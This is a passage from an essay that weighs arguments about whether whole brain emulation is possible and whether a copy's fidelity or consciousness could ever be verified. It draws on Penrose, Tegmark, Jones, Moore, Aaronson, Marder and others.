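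The whole debate is also about an idealised mind, as *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* explains. A real mathematician produces a finite number of statements before she dies, and a computer could in principle store them all. Lucas replied that what matters is what she could have done. That seems fair, since a stored list would be at best a simulation, not an emulation. Still, using Gödel's theorem against emulation requires showing that an actual brain, with its limited time and memory, does something uncomputable, and the Gödel argument does not show this. If the argument were sound, it would prove emulation impossible, but it depends on knowledge that nobody has.

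### Quantum processes in the brain

Penrose took the Gödel argument as a reason to look for uncomputable physics in the brain. With the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff, he proposed that this physics occurs in microtubules, which are made of tubulin, a protein that can take more than one shape. In their theory, called Orch OR, many tubulin molecules enter a superposition, a quantum state that combines two shapes at once. They proposed that gravity makes the superposition collapse after some milliseconds, and that this collapse is uncomputable and its outcome influences the neuron.

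For this to work, the superposition has to survive until gravity collapses it. Superpositions are fragile because of decoherence, which happens when the surroundings interact with an object in a way that depends on its position. The superposition is then lost for all practical purposes. *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes* (Tegmark, 1999) gives the example of a speck of dust in water. If the speck were in two places a centimetre apart, the first collision with a water molecule would destroy the superposition.

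Tegmark then estimated how long superpositions could last in a brain. When a neuron fires, roughly a million sodium ions cross its membrane. If a neuron were both firing and resting, all those ions would be on both sides of the membrane at once, in positions about ten nanometres apart. Collisions with water molecules and other ions would destroy that superposition in about 10⁻²⁰ seconds. For a superposition in microtubules, his estimate was about 10⁻¹³ seconds. The brain processes that matter for thought take between a thousandth and a tenth of a second, so neither superposition would last nearly long enough to play a part in them.

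Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński, in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, concede the point about firing neurons, which play no part in their theory. They dispute the microtubule figure. Tegmark's formula for the decoherence time τ is

**τ ≈ 4πε₀a³√(mkT) / (Nq²s)**

where a is the distance to a nearby ion, m the ion's mass, T the temperature, N the number of elementary charges in the superposition, q the size of one such charge, and s how far apart the superposed positions are. (The other two symbols are constants of nature.) Tegmark set s to the width of a microtubule, 24 nanometres. In Orch OR the atomic nuclei are displaced only by about their own width, which is some ten million times less. That change alone would lengthen the time from 10⁻¹³ to about 10⁻⁶ seconds. Hagan and colleagues also object that the formula makes superpositions last longer at higher temperatures, when they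 should last less long.

With further corrections, they arrive at 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds, still at least ten times too short. To close the gap, they suggest that the cell's energy supply keeps the water around microtubules ordered, and that a gel of the protein actin extends this protection. This would give 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ seconds, which is still shorter than the half second that a superposition of a billion tubulin molecules needs to collapse in one of their own examples, though larger superpositions would collapse sooner.

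These estimates depend heavily on the model, and published figures for microtubules differ by a factor of about a thousand trillion. *Quantum Models of Mind* alone calculated 10⁻⁹ seconds for one kind of interaction with the surroundings and 10⁻¹⁶ seconds for another. Calculations have not strictly ruled out long-lived superpositions in microtubules, but only the most favourable assumptions allow them. *Nontrivial quantum effects in biology* (2007) judged large-scale quantum coherence in the brain very implausible.

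According to the review *Quantum effects in the brain* (2019), Hameroff and Penrose also cite experiments that found resonances in single microtubules at frequencies from kilohertz to gigahertz. These are weak evidence for quantum computing, because classical objects such as bells resonate too. The review also notes growing acceptance that quantum mechanics can explain some things about living organisms, but this is a much more modest idea than a quantum computation spread over thousands of neurons.

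Even if the brain turns out to be a quantum computer, it would still be computable, and another quantum computer could simulate it, as a physicist noted in a comment on an essay in The New Atlantis. Emulation would then have to wait for large quantum computers and for a way to read the relevant states, which the no-cloning theorem may restrict.

Penrose and Hameroff's theory would rule out emulation only because it also claims that gravity collapses quantum states by an uncomputable rule. Nothing in the decoherence debate supports that claim, and the main reason to believe it was the Gödel argument. As Chalmers puts it, readers unconvinced by Gödelian arguments have little reason to accept that physics is uncomputable.

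### Continuity, noise and chaos

Brains differ from digital computers in more obvious ways that involve no exotic physics. Quantities in a brain vary continuously, chance affects every step, and tiny differences can grow. Several authors infer that no digital model could accurately track what a brain does.

The claim about continuity has a serious mathematical version. Campero and colleagues cite Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards, who proved that some differential equations have solutions that an analog device could compute but no discrete machine can. If the brain relied on such solutions, digital emulation would be impossible. Nobody has shown that it does, and noise would blur any infinitely precise quantities it needed.

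Shores argues instead that noise may be useful to a brain, because it pushes neurons to try out new connections. Shores cites A. F. Murray (1991), which found that analog noise helped neural networks learn significantly more than digital noise did, and concludes that emulation needs analog noise because it can take infinitely many values. This doesn't follow. A program can draw random numbers in steps much finer than a synapse could register, and anyone who distrusts those numbers can connect a physical source of noise.

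His other worry is that neural noise may be what the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot called "wild". In ordinary randomness, such as repeated coin tosses, events are independent and extreme results are very rare. In wild randomness, extreme events are much more common, and each one can affect what happens long afterwards, as in Mandelbrot's example of stock market crashes. Wild randomness is hard to predict, but programmers routinely generate it. The fluctuations in a neuron's voltage are also limited. By Tegmark's figures, the voltage swings between about −70 and +30 millivolts.

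Chaos is the most popular of these objections because it makes small errors grow so fast. Suppose, for illustration, that errors in a brain model double every ten milliseconds. After one second they have doubled a hundred times and grown by a factor of about 10³⁰. To predict the brain's exact state one second ahead, modellers would have to know its present state to thirty more decimal places than they want in the prediction. Heat alone makes such precision hopeless, because it disturbs every molecule by far more than the thirtieth decimal place.

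If brains are chaotic in this way, nobody will ever predict exactly what a particular brain does over a long period. But an emulation only has to do things that the original might have done, with about the right probability. Similarly, weather forecasters cannot say whether it will rain in London on a given day next July, but they know roughly how warm and wet a London July is. A weather model can simulate a realistic July even if it gets every individual day wrong.

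Shores's own example of copying a slot machine shows the difference. A copy that always paid out on the same pulls as the original would let its owner predict the original, which defeats the purpose of a slot machine. A faithful copy has the same odds but pays out independently. Shores accepts this, and worries that an emulated person could therefore drift far from the original and become someone else. That is a problem for people who hope to survive as a copy, but it does not prevent an emulation from having the original's memories and skills when it starts.

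A better objection concerns errors that are not random. An essay in The New Atlantis notes that small inaccuracies in a model's parts could cancel out as noise or add up to wildly different behaviour. If every synapse in a model were one per cent too strong, the errors would all push in the same direction. The model might then have seizures that the original never had, and adding random noise, however well chosen, would not correct that.

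One commenter in the 2012 forum thread *PZ Myers on the Infeasibility of Whole Brain Emulation* argues that brains are too robust to depend on such small details, since people recover after being clinically dead in the cold. This is somewhat reassuring about brief disturbances, because living tissue can correct itself afterwards. But a model with the wrong rules for self-correction may not recover, so modellers would have to measure the parameters well enough and test the results.

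The other well-known argument from complexity, by Landgrebe and Smith, is much the same. In the 2022 version, they argue that consciousness depends on a chaotic coupling of brain, body and environment that digital machines can only approximate, which Campero and colleagues classify as a claim of strict impossibility. But emulation requires only approximation. Landgrebe and Smith's remaining claim is that nobody can obtain the right equations and parameters. This is a claim about scale separation and measurement, and it would make emulation infeasible if it were true.

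### Molecular detail

In *Your mind will not be uploaded* (2014), the physicist Richard Jones makes the best case that those problems are too hard. He accepts that the brain is a kind of computer, sees no need for new physics to explain it, and doubts that it could sustain the quantum coherence Penrose's theory requires. His objection is about how much detail an emulation would need.

Engineers can emulate one computer chip on another because people designed chips to have a clean boundary between physics and logic. Jones argues that because nobody designed the brain, there is no reason to expect it to have such a boundary. The brain also changes its own physical structure as it processes information, unlike a chip running software.

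Jones thinks that the basic unit of information processing in living things is the molecule. A protein can work like a logic gate because it changes shape when certain chemicals bind to it, which switches its activity on or off. Single cells such as amoebas use networks of these proteins to find food and avoid poisons, without any neurons. Neurons evolved from cells that already worked this way and added fast electrical signalling. Ion channels, the release of neurotransmitters and the strengthening of synapses all still depend on proteins that change shape. So to specify the state of a brain, we would need to know where each kind of relevant molecule is, how many there are and what state they are in. Jones cannot foresee any advance in computing that would make it possible to simulate all this.

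A synapse works by means of molecules, but that doesn't settle whether a model must represent each of them, and neither does the brain's lack of a designer. Evolution has produced at least one fairly clean digital code, since cells read DNA as a sequence of four letters and most of the jostling of its atoms doesn't affect the reading. Useful simplifications also don't have to be digital. A chemist can calculate how fast a reaction runs in a beaker from concentrations, without following any molecule. Jones's own molecular simulation of a receptor would replace the surrounding water with a random force, which is already a form of scale separation.

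An emulation may also need molecular measurements without having to simulate the molecules. Jones points out that the equations for each synapse need their own parameters, which change over time and which nobody can measure in a living brain. Kording and colleagues propose a possible answer, which is to translate molecular images into parameters. If this worked, a scan would have to capture a great deal of molecular detail once, and the running model could then use a few numbers per synapse, plus rules for how they change. That would greatly reduce the computing but not the scanning.

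The scanning may be the harder part. The biologist PZ Myers, whose post started the 2012 thread, had prepared zebrafish brains a few hundred microns long for electron microscopy. Even strong chemical fixatives took hundreds of milliseconds to act, and the tissue began to degrade in that time. Freezing a sample by slamming it against a block cooled with liquid helium took only a tenth of a millisecond, but preserved the tissue well only within about five microns of the surface. By twenty microns, ice crystals had disrupted it. Myers thought that a scan would need, among other things, the concentration of every ion in every compartment and the position of rare molecules in every dendritic spine, the tiny bumps on a neuron that receive many of its synapses. The ion concentrations are probably unnecessary, because they change from moment to moment and a scan need not capture a brain's momentary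 activity. The rare molecules are a more serious concern, because some may help to store memories.

The strength of Jones's computing objection also depends on how detailed the emulation must be. In the roadmap's estimates, following single molecules takes 10⁴³ operations per second, which may well be out of reach forever. Tracking the states and locations of protein complexes takes up to 10³⁰, which is about a trillion times what the fastest supercomputers reached in 2022 but well within what physics allows. Jones's description of the brain seems closer to this second level of detail.

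None of this makes emulation physically impossible. Jones's case so far relies only on known physics and on limits to what people can measure and compute. He is confident that nobody now alive will be uploaded. He is less certain that uploading can never happen, but remains sceptical. In The Conversation in 2016, he wrote that no conceivable increase in computing power would let anyone simulate a brain molecule by molecule, so emulation would be possible only if someone could separate the brain's logical operations from the molecular detail. Most proponents would agree that emulation must work at a coarser level than molecules, but would add that the operations need not be digital.

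Jones does add one argument against uploading in principle, though "only very tentatively". The forces between molecules arise partly from quantum fluctuations, which he thinks are the source of the randomness in cells. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has speculated that some quantum events are so unpredictable that nobody could even assign them probabilities. If such events affected what neurons do, no simulation could predict a person's future behaviour. But Jones's definition of uploading requires accurate prediction of what the individual will do, which is stricter than Sandberg and Bostrom's definition of emulation. If such events did shape behaviour, a modeller could not check that an emulation had the right probabilities, but the emulation could still do things that the original might have done.

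### Which arguments would forbid emulation?

| Argument | Effect if sound | Premise it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel's theorem (Lucas, Penrose) | Forbids emulation | We know that our own reasoning is consistent |
| Uncomputable collapse (Penrose and Hameroff) | Forbids emulation | Gravity collapses superpositions by an uncomputable rule, and this affects neurons |
| Uncomputable analog processes | Forbids digital emulation | The brain uses solutions that no digital computer can approximate closely enough |
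| The brain as an ordinary quantum computer | Raises the cost | Superpositions in the brain last for milliseconds |
| Noise and chaos (Shores) | Rules out exact prediction, and raises the cost of measurement | An emulation must follow one exact future |
| Molecular detail (Jones) | Raises the cost, perhaps beyond what people can ever pay | No coarser level of detail is enough |

The arguments that emulation is impossible have the weakest premises. The first depends on a kind of self-knowledge that leads to contradiction, and the other two depend on processes that nobody has observed in a brain. Jones's argument has a weaker conclusion but better support, because it starts from chemistry that biologists already accept and fails only if some coarser description is good enough. If none is, emulation could require so many resources that it is infeasible even though no law forbids it. The arguments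 from Gödel and quantum gravity should therefore lower P(feasible) little, and Jones's argument about proteins should lower it more.

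## Could it be unknowable in principle whether a copy matches the brain?

A sceptic can accept that nobody has proved emulation impossible but argue that research will never settle whether it is possible. On this view, a copy either matches the original brain or doesn't, but no one could ever find out which. Emulation would then remain "not known to be impossible" however long neuroscientists kept working.

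This objection has better foundations than the arguments from Gödel or quantum gravity. To check a copy, people have to measure the original brain and infer from the measurements how it works, and both steps have proven limits. Unlike those arguments, the objection allows that somebody might build a perfect emulation, but concludes that nobody could ever confirm it was perfect.

### Three grades of ignorance

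A fact is *unknown* if existing methods could reveal it but nobody has applied them. The wiring of a fruit fly that hatched this morning is unknown in this sense, because laboratories have already mapped it in other adult fruit flies.

A fact is *unknowable with present methods* if finding it out would take an instrument or technique that nobody has. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no method has yet captured single spikes from more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once, though better microscopes might change that.

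A fact is *unknowable in principle* if the laws of nature or of logic rule out every method of discovering it. Showing this requires a proof or a well-supported law. Being unable to think of a method is not enough.

Whether we can know that a copy matches the brain also depends on what has to match, which could be the exact state of every particle or only the way the brain responds, learns and remembers. A limit on how precisely we can know the state of the particles matters to emulation only if what the brain does depends on details finer than that limit.

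### Does a close enough look destroy what it looks at?

The oldest version of the objection comes from *Light and Life* (1933), an address that Niels Bohr, a founder of quantum theory, gave to a congress on light therapy in Copenhagen in August 1932. Physicists had recently learned that an experiment that locates an electron precisely cannot also measure its momentum precisely, and vice versa. Bohr called the descriptions by position and by momentum complementary, because each is correct but no single experiment supports both.

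Bohr suggested that life and atomic detail might exclude each other in a similar way. Measuring the state of every atom in an animal would require interference drastic enough to kill it. To keep the animal alive, an experimenter would have to leave its atoms some freedom, and that freedom might be just large enough to keep the ultimate workings of life hidden. *Mario Ageno and the status of biophysics* recounts that Bohr concluded in 1932 that biologists should accept life as an elementary fact, much as physicists accept the quantum of action, which classical mechanics cannot explain. In a 1955 lecture, reprinted in his *Atomic Physics and Human Knowledge*, he still warned that any arrangement for describing an organism's functioning in atomic terms may be "incompatible with the display of life".

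Killing the animal to measure its brain's atoms would make an emulation impossible to check, though it would not in itself prevent one, since technicians map brains after death anyway. While the brain was alive, observers could watch what it did but would not know its atoms. Once they knew the atoms, they could no longer see what the brain would have done next, so they could not confirm that this arrangement of atoms produces that behaviour.

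*Atomic theory and biology* (2012), notes apparently written by the philosopher Karl Popper for a talk to medical researchers, gives the obvious reply that there is no good evidence that one has to kill an organism to learn how it works. Biologists were already examining living things with X-rays and electrical instruments, and organisms may be robust enough to withstand a full investigation. The notes also question whether disturbing a cell is comparable to disturbing an atom.

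Later work in neuroscience supports this reply, at least for neurons. Researchers can record the activity of thousands of cells in a living animal and then map the wiring of the same brain. Datasets with both measurements are rare because they are expensive and difficult to make, not because one measurement prevents the other.

According to the notes, explaining how an organism functions is also a different problem from producing one, so people might find a procedure that reliably made life in a test tube without being able to state the laws by which it works. Proponents of emulation similarly hope to copy a brain without understanding how the whole produces intelligence. Even if Bohr were right about explanation, it would not follow that copying must fail.

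Biology also later explained much of what Bohr thought might stay hidden. His ideas drew the physicist Max Delbrück into biology, where Delbrück helped found molecular genetics. Biologists worked out how DNA carries heredity without following each atom in a living cell. Thirty years after the Copenhagen address, Bohr reframed his thesis in his last public lecture. *Physical Principles of Quantum Biology* (2025) describes the result as a complementarity between describing an organism's individual atoms and describing its activity as a whole. This version does not rule out an emulation at the level of neurons or proteins, which needs neither a complete list of atoms nor a single description of the whole.

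### Details that nobody can copy

Examining a system can destroy information about it, even when quantum effects play no role. A sealed box might contain two hidden digits, each 0 or 1. The left button displays the left digit and erases the right one, and the right button does the reverse. Any two possible contents differ in at least one digit, so one of the buttons would tell them apart, but no sequence of presses reveals both digits. The mathematician Edward Moore described machines with this property in *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956) and compared them with quantum uncertainty.

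Two identical boxes solve the problem, because the tester can press a different button on each. So if people could duplicate a brain's exact state before examining it, destructive measurements would not matter much. The no-cloning theorem rules out such duplication for quantum states.

Aaronson, in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), sketches the proof. A quantum bit can be in state |0⟩, in state |1⟩, or in a superposition α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, where the numbers α and β determine how likely a measurement is to find 0 or 1. Suppose a machine correctly copies |0⟩ into |0⟩|0⟩ and |1⟩ into |1⟩|1⟩. Quantum evolution is linear, which means that a superposition evolves into the same superposition of the separate results. If someone feeds α|0⟩ + β|1⟩ into the machine, it therefore produces

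**α|0⟩|0⟩ + β|1⟩|1⟩**

Two real copies would be in the state

**(α|0⟩ + β|1⟩)(α|0⟩ + β|1⟩) = α²|0⟩|0⟩ + αβ|0⟩|1⟩ + αβ|1⟩|0⟩ + β²|1⟩|1⟩**

The first expression has no middle terms, so the two agree only if α or β is zero, meaning the original was a plain 0 or 1. A machine can therefore copy ordinary bits but not an unknown superposition.

No one can confirm that two single quantum bits in unknown states are the same. Physicists have a procedure called the swap test, which two identical states always pass, but two completely different states also pass it half the time. The test can therefore prove that two states differ, but not that they match.

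If quantum mechanics is correct, an unknown quantum state of a single system cannot be fully determined, even in principle, and the no-cloning theorem rules out copying it exactly. These limits would apply to brains if what a person does depended on unknown quantum states. They do not apply to ordinary information, which is why photocopiers work and cells can duplicate their DNA. If memories consist of which synapses exist and how strong they are, the no-cloning theorem does not prevent a scanner from copying them.

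Aaronson considers whether brains also depend on the other kind of detail. His main interest is free will, which he approaches through "Knightian freedom", his term for unpredictability that even probabilities cannot describe. The term comes from the economist Frank Knight, and Jones's tentative argument relies on the same kind of unpredictability. Unlike Penrose, Aaronson does not propose new laws of physics. He looks for this freedom in the universe's starting conditions, which might include quantum states that nothing has measured since. If a brain amplified one of these states into a neural spike, a choice could depend on something that no scanner could have copied beforehand.

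On this view, behavioural tests could mislead everyone. Aaronson allows that a "mockup" of a person might be good enough to fool their friends, but it could still lack the details that made the original choose one way rather than another.

He does not claim that brains work like this. He leaves open whether the brain has a "clean digital abstraction layer", meaning a level that contains everything relevant to a person's thinking and that scanners could read without disturbing the quantum details underneath. He also describes evidence that would count strongly against his picture, such as a machine that could scan people and then reliably predict their choices.

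This means Aaronson supports the sceptic less than he first appears to. If a readable layer exists, people could learn that it does by copying brains at that level and finding that the copies work. The question could be unknowable only if no such layer exists, because a poor scanner could then explain each failed copy.

Scientific American's *Free Will and Quantum Clones* replies that the argument matters only as far as quantum effects influence what a brain does. If their influence is slight, a computer could predict most of a person's decisions. Tegmark's estimates of how quickly superpositions collapse suggest that it is slight, but they don't fully rule out Aaronson's idea, since a single molecular event can make a neuron fire even if no superposition lasts. His idea depends on such events having no probabilities, because an emulation could reproduce any probabilities they had. Nobody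 has observed a brain event without probabilities, and it is hard to see what such an observation would look like.

### What a sealed machine does not reveal

Moore's 1956 paper also shows a limit on what could be inferred from the results even if measurement were no problem. He considered a tester who can send inputs to a machine with a finite number of internal states and watch its outputs, but cannot open it. Moore proved that for any such machine and any finite experiment, some other machine would have given exactly the same results but differs from the first in a way that a further experiment could reveal.

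To prove this, suppose the experiment lasts 1,000 steps. A second machine could behave exactly like the first for all of them, but have a hidden counter that makes it behave differently at step 1,001. A longer experiment doesn't solve the problem, because the counter could be longer too. Testing several identical machines doesn't help either, as long as the total number of tests is finite.

No finite set of behavioural tests can prove that a copy matches the brain, because the copy could pass a thousand hours of conversation and go wrong in the next minute. The same limit applies to tests of bridges and new drugs, and people still learn a good deal from those. If a copy differed from its original in 0.3 per cent of situations, it would have only about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 1,000 randomly chosen situations without a mismatch (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Getting through all 1,000 would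 therefore be good evidence that mismatches are rarer than that, but little evidence about situations very unlike the ones in the sample.

Moore also found that a finite experiment can identify the machine, apart from differences that would never affect its outputs, if the tester knows an upper limit on the number of internal states and the machine can get from any state to any other. A brain is finite in size, so its number of states presumably has some limit, but exhaustive testing would be hopeless. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of just 100 yes-or-no inputs, and running them all at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years.

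The other condition also fails for brains. A brain learns from each test and cannot return to its earlier state. Experimenters could restart an emulation before every test, but they could not do the same with the original brain. If they destroyed the original to make the copy, they could not test it again.

The best reply is that researchers can open the machine. A hidden counter needs physical parts, and someone who looks inside may find none. Moore's theorem assumes a sealed machine, so it does not apply to researchers who can also map the wiring, measure the proteins and watch single neurons. Their problem is instead whether all this internal evidence fits only one model.

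### Many settings, one rhythm

A model is identifiable if it fits the available data better than any other model does. Suppose one neuron pushes another with a total strength of 6. This could come from two synapses of strength 3 or one synapse of strength 6. Recording the same response repeatedly will not show which is right, but counting the synapses under an electron microscope could. So could destroying one synapse, because the push would then fall to 3 if there were two synapses and to 0 if there was only one.

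Real circuits have many more unknowns. In *Similar Network Activity from Disparate Circuit Parameters* (2004), Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder studied a small circuit that drives stomach muscles in lobsters and crabs. Three groups of cells in the circuit fire repeatedly in a fixed order. The team represented each group by one model cell, chose five or six versions of each cell, and gave each of the seven connections between them five or six possible strengths. They simulated every combination, more than 20 million circuits in all.

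About 450,000 of these, or roughly 2 per cent, produced a rhythm that fell within the range of real lobsters on every measure the team used. The successful circuits differed substantially, and two could have nearly identical rhythms even though a given connection was strong in one and weak in the other. A modeller who had recorded only the rhythm could not tell which of them was the right one.

This is the sceptic's best experimental evidence, but it matters more for some goals than for others. Marder's laboratory later found that real crabs with similar rhythms also differ severalfold in the quantities of particular ion channels. A generic emulation of a lobster's circuit may therefore have no single correct setting, but an emulation of one particular lobster does have one, which cannot be identified from the rhythm alone.

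Perturbing a circuit can reveal differences that don't show in its ordinary activity. When Marder's group warmed the same circuit in crabs, its rhythm persisted over a wide range of temperatures but broke down at high enough ones, in different ways in different animals. Two models that match at normal temperature might also give different results in a fever. This is a reason to distrust a match found only under normal conditions, but modellers can also use such tests to choose between candidate models.

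In *Prediction of Neural Activity in Connectome-Constrained Recurrent Networks* (2025), Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar asked how much a connectome would help to predict neural activity. They built artificial "teacher" networks to stand in for real nervous systems. They gave each "student" network its teacher's exact connections but not the properties of the teacher's individual neurons, such as how readily each one responds. They then trained the student to reproduce the teacher's activity.

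Matching the teacher's connections often constrained the student very little, and a student with the wrong neuron properties could still behave quite differently from the teacher. But when the researchers also trained the student on recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons, its activity tended to match the teacher's in the unrecorded neurons too. How many recordings it needed depended mainly on how complex the network's overall activity was, not on how many neurons the network had.

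That is encouraging for mammals, where nobody expects to record every cell. But the experiment was easier than modelling a real brain. The teacher and student used the same kind of equations, so a perfect match was possible with the right numbers. A modeller of a real brain may be using the wrong equations, for instance ones that leave out a signalling chemical that matters. Even the best-fitting numbers could then give wrong predictions in new situations.

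Zanichelli and colleagues similarly argue that, with real data, passive recordings alone often cannot determine a model's parameters uniquely, and they call for targeted perturbations. With optogenetics, for instance, researchers use light to switch chosen neurons on or off and watch how the others respond. Researchers have now proposed using this method to work out how every neuron in a small worm turns its inputs into outputs. Testing a model on recordings that weren't used to fit it also helps, because a model with too many adjustable parameters can fit the original data for the wrong reasons but will usually do worse on new data.

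None of this guarantees that only one model will remain. But if two remain after every possible recording and perturbation, they predict the same behaviour in every situation anyone could arrange. Either would do for someone who wants a copy that acts, learns and remembers like the original, though the choice might matter for consciousness, if that could differ without affecting behaviour. The more serious worry is that the copy differs from the brain in ways that some possible test would reveal, but nobody ever thinks of that test. Such differences would be unknown, perhaps for a very long time, but not unknowable in principle.

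### How close is close enough?

No brain matches itself perfectly from one day to the next. A person's reaction times vary, and so do their scores on a memory test taken twice. No test could require a copy to match the original more closely than the original matches itself.

Linssen and Koene want to turn this into a practical measure they call fidelity, meaning how closely the emulation's characteristics correspond to those of the original person. They propose tests at two levels. The first would compare how often neurons fire, how the gaps between spikes are distributed, which neurons fire together, and how the network responds to a stimulus. Such tests can catch errors that the software introduces. For example, if a simulation advances in time steps that are too large, its neurons may fire in artificial unison, an effect that gradually disappears as the steps get smaller.

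The second level concerns behaviour. Linssen and Koene list dozens of tests that psychologists already use. In an N-back task, someone watches a sequence of letters and responds whenever a letter matches the one N places earlier. In the Stroop test, people see the word "red" printed in green and have to name the ink colour. Others involve mazes, mental rotation, retelling a story or playing an instrument. Personal tests would also cover the individual's memories and field of expertise.

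The aim is a matching profile and not a high score. If the original person was dyslexic, the emulation should be dyslexic too.

A stranger could easily match the original on one test by chance, but would be much less likely to match on a large battery of tests. Suppose one stranger in five would score within the original's normal range on any given test. If ten tests were independent, only about one stranger in ten million would match on all of them. Real tests would not be independent, because people who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others. Questions about private memories would probably distinguish people better than ten more cognitive tests.

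Linssen and Koene acknowledge that there is no standard battery of tests for networks or for behaviour. Nobody has established which tests are necessary, which duplicate each other, or what score should count as adequate. Results stated in spikes are hard to interpret because researchers cannot yet generally tell what the spikes mean. Linssen and Koene want tests at several levels because they allow that the link between activity at different scales "might be fundamentally inaccessible to inquiry". They consider passing a comprehensive battery necessary for fidelity but not sufficient.

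Waking up without a biological body could change someone's personality, needs and goals, and a test given later could not easily distinguish this change from a copying error. Linssen and Koene therefore suggest testing the emulation immediately after the procedure. The original would have to take the same tests beforehand, and if the scan was destructive, nobody could ask the original any new questions afterwards.

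Instead of verifying every copy from scratch, researchers could validate the procedure on many animals, including with tests the modellers had not seen, and then rely on it where fewer checks are possible. Doctors use a blood test in much the same way, after earlier studies have compared its results with more direct evidence of the disease. The inference from animals to people would still be uncertain, but in a familiar way.

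### A prize for reading a memory

Aspirational Neuroscience, a community of neuroscientists run by Kenneth Hayworth, offers a $100,000 prize that could test part of this directly. According to the podcast Brain Inspired, the winner must identify one nontrivial memory that an animal had from a map of its brain's synaptic connections. In *Can neuroscientists decode memories solely from a map of synaptic connections?*, Middlebrooks (2025) put the question to five experts from Google Research, the Allen Institute, the Ernst Strüngmann Institute, the company E11 Bio and the Carboncopies Foundation at that year's Society for Neuroscience conference.

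A convincing experiment could have a simple design. Trainers might teach each animal one of two tasks, chosen at random, and a separate team would then try to identify which task each animal had learned, using only the maps. If the team got all ten out of ten animals right, luck would be an unlikely explanation, since guessing would succeed on average only once in 1,024 tries.

Success would show that at least some memories survive in the wiring in a form that people can read. That would be evidence for scale separation, because people would have read them without molecular detail. It would still be well short of an emulation, since finding one memory is much easier than reproducing everything the brain does with it.

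A failure to find the memory would be harder to interpret. The memory might depend on proteins that the map does not show, or the readers might not know what to look for. The map might also be wrong, since people still have to proofread connections by hand, which the panel discussed as a major bottleneck. Linssen and Koene report that proofreading of a fruit fly larva's connectome suggested that some synapses were missing from the reconstruction. Such omissions could erase or distort the memory being sought.

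The panel also had trouble with the terms of the challenge, because neuroscientists do not agree on what counts as a memory, let alone a nontrivial one. But people can settle that by writing clearer rules, and a question that judges can decide using such rules is not obviously beyond the reach of science.

### Earlier claims that something could never be known

In 1835 the French philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that people might determine the shapes, distances, sizes and motions of the stars, but never their chemical composition. He had a sensible reason. Chemists of his day analysed substances by handling them, and nobody could fetch a piece of a star.

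Two decades before Comte made his claim, Joseph von Fraunhofer had mapped hundreds of dark lines in the spectrum of sunlight. In 1859 Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen showed that each element has its own pattern of lines, which meant that light from the sun and stars contained evidence of what they are made of. They began to identify elements in the sun, and astronomers soon did the same for other stars. Comte had treated something unknowable with the methods of his time as unknowable in principle, because he assumed that learning what a thing is made of requires a sample of it.

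Someone who insists that verifying a copied brain requires knowing the state of every atom may be making the same mistake. There may be indirect evidence, such as responses to perturbations or memories that the copy reports and other people can confirm.

The German physiologist Emil du Bois-Reymond, who had studied the electricity of nerves, made a claim in 1872 that nobody has refuted in the way that Kirchhoff and Bunsen refuted Comte. He told an audience of scientists in Leipzig that we do not know the ultimate nature of matter and force, or how matter gives rise to consciousness, and that we never will. His word for this was *ignorabimus*, "we shall not know". For the sake of argument, he granted complete knowledge of the position and motion of every particle in the brain, and he thought that consciousness would remain unexplained even then. So although he is sometimes cited as a general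 pessimist about the brain, his claim does not support the view that a copy's physical match is unknowable.

Confidence that every question has an answer we can find can also be mistaken. David Hilbert expressed that confidence in a speech in Königsberg in 1930, when he rejected the *ignorabimus*, the claim that some things will never be known, and ended with the words "We must know, we shall know." The day before, at a conference in the same city, Gödel had announced his result about unprovable truths.

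Comte's mistake is a reason to be suspicious of such claims, but it does not refute the others. Famous failures are also a biased sample, because textbooks report when someone learns what a philosopher called unknowable, and there is nothing to report when the philosopher was right. The grounds for each claim are a more useful guide. Comte's only ground was that no method existed. The no-cloning theorem follows from the linearity of quantum mechanics, and Moore's result is mathematical, so better instruments will not overturn either.

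But these theorems show only that nobody can duplicate an unknown quantum state or identify a machine with certainty by testing it from outside. To conclude that nobody could ever know whether a copy matches a brain, the sceptic also has to show that the brain's behaviour depends on details no scanner can copy, or that evidence from inside the brain can never rule out every difference that matters. Neuroscientists can investigate both claims, starting with animals small enough to record and map completely.

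## Could anyone ever know whether an emulation is conscious?

An emulation could pass every test of memory, skill and neural activity and still leave people unsure whether it was conscious, that is, whether it had experiences. Seth (2025), in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, uses the philosopher Thomas Nagel's definition that a system is conscious if there is something it is like to be that system. For example, it probably feels like something to be a bat but not to be a stone.

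Researchers can test whether an emulation works as a model by comparing it with brain recordings and behaviour, but whether it is conscious is a separate question. A perfect model might feel nothing, while one with half its synapses wrong might be conscious and suffering severely.

We usually judge whether people are conscious by what they do and say. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, point out that this can mislead us even with humans. A sleepwalker may talk while experiencing little or nothing, and someone lying still and silent may be dreaming vividly.

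The problem is worse with an emulation, because it copies the very processes that lead a person to say "my head hurts". If it works, it will say this in the same situations as the original, whether or not it has a headache. Let C mean that the emulation is conscious and R that it reports experiences. Bayes's rule gives

**P(C given R) = P(R given C) × P(C) / [P(R given C) × P(C) + P(R given not C) × P(not C)]**

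A working emulation reports that it is conscious whether or not it is, so P(R given C) and P(R given not C) are both 1, and the right-hand side reduces to P(C). Someone who thought the emulation 30 per cent likely to be conscious should still think so after a long and moving conversation with it. To improve on that estimate, people need a theory about which physical systems have experiences, and the leading theories imply different answers for emulations.

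### Functionalism and gradual replacement

Functionalists hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role. Pain, for example, is the state that injuries typically cause and that makes people wince, complain and avoid whatever hurt them. If that is right, it doesn't matter what a mind is made of, and an emulation that reproduces all the roles has the experiences too.

Critics reply with strange examples. The philosopher Ned Block imagined the population of China organised to pass signals as neurons do, and John Searle imagined a system of water pipes. It seems absurd that either would feel anything, but *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (Chalmers, 1995) points out that it seems just as odd that the 100 billion cells of a brain do.

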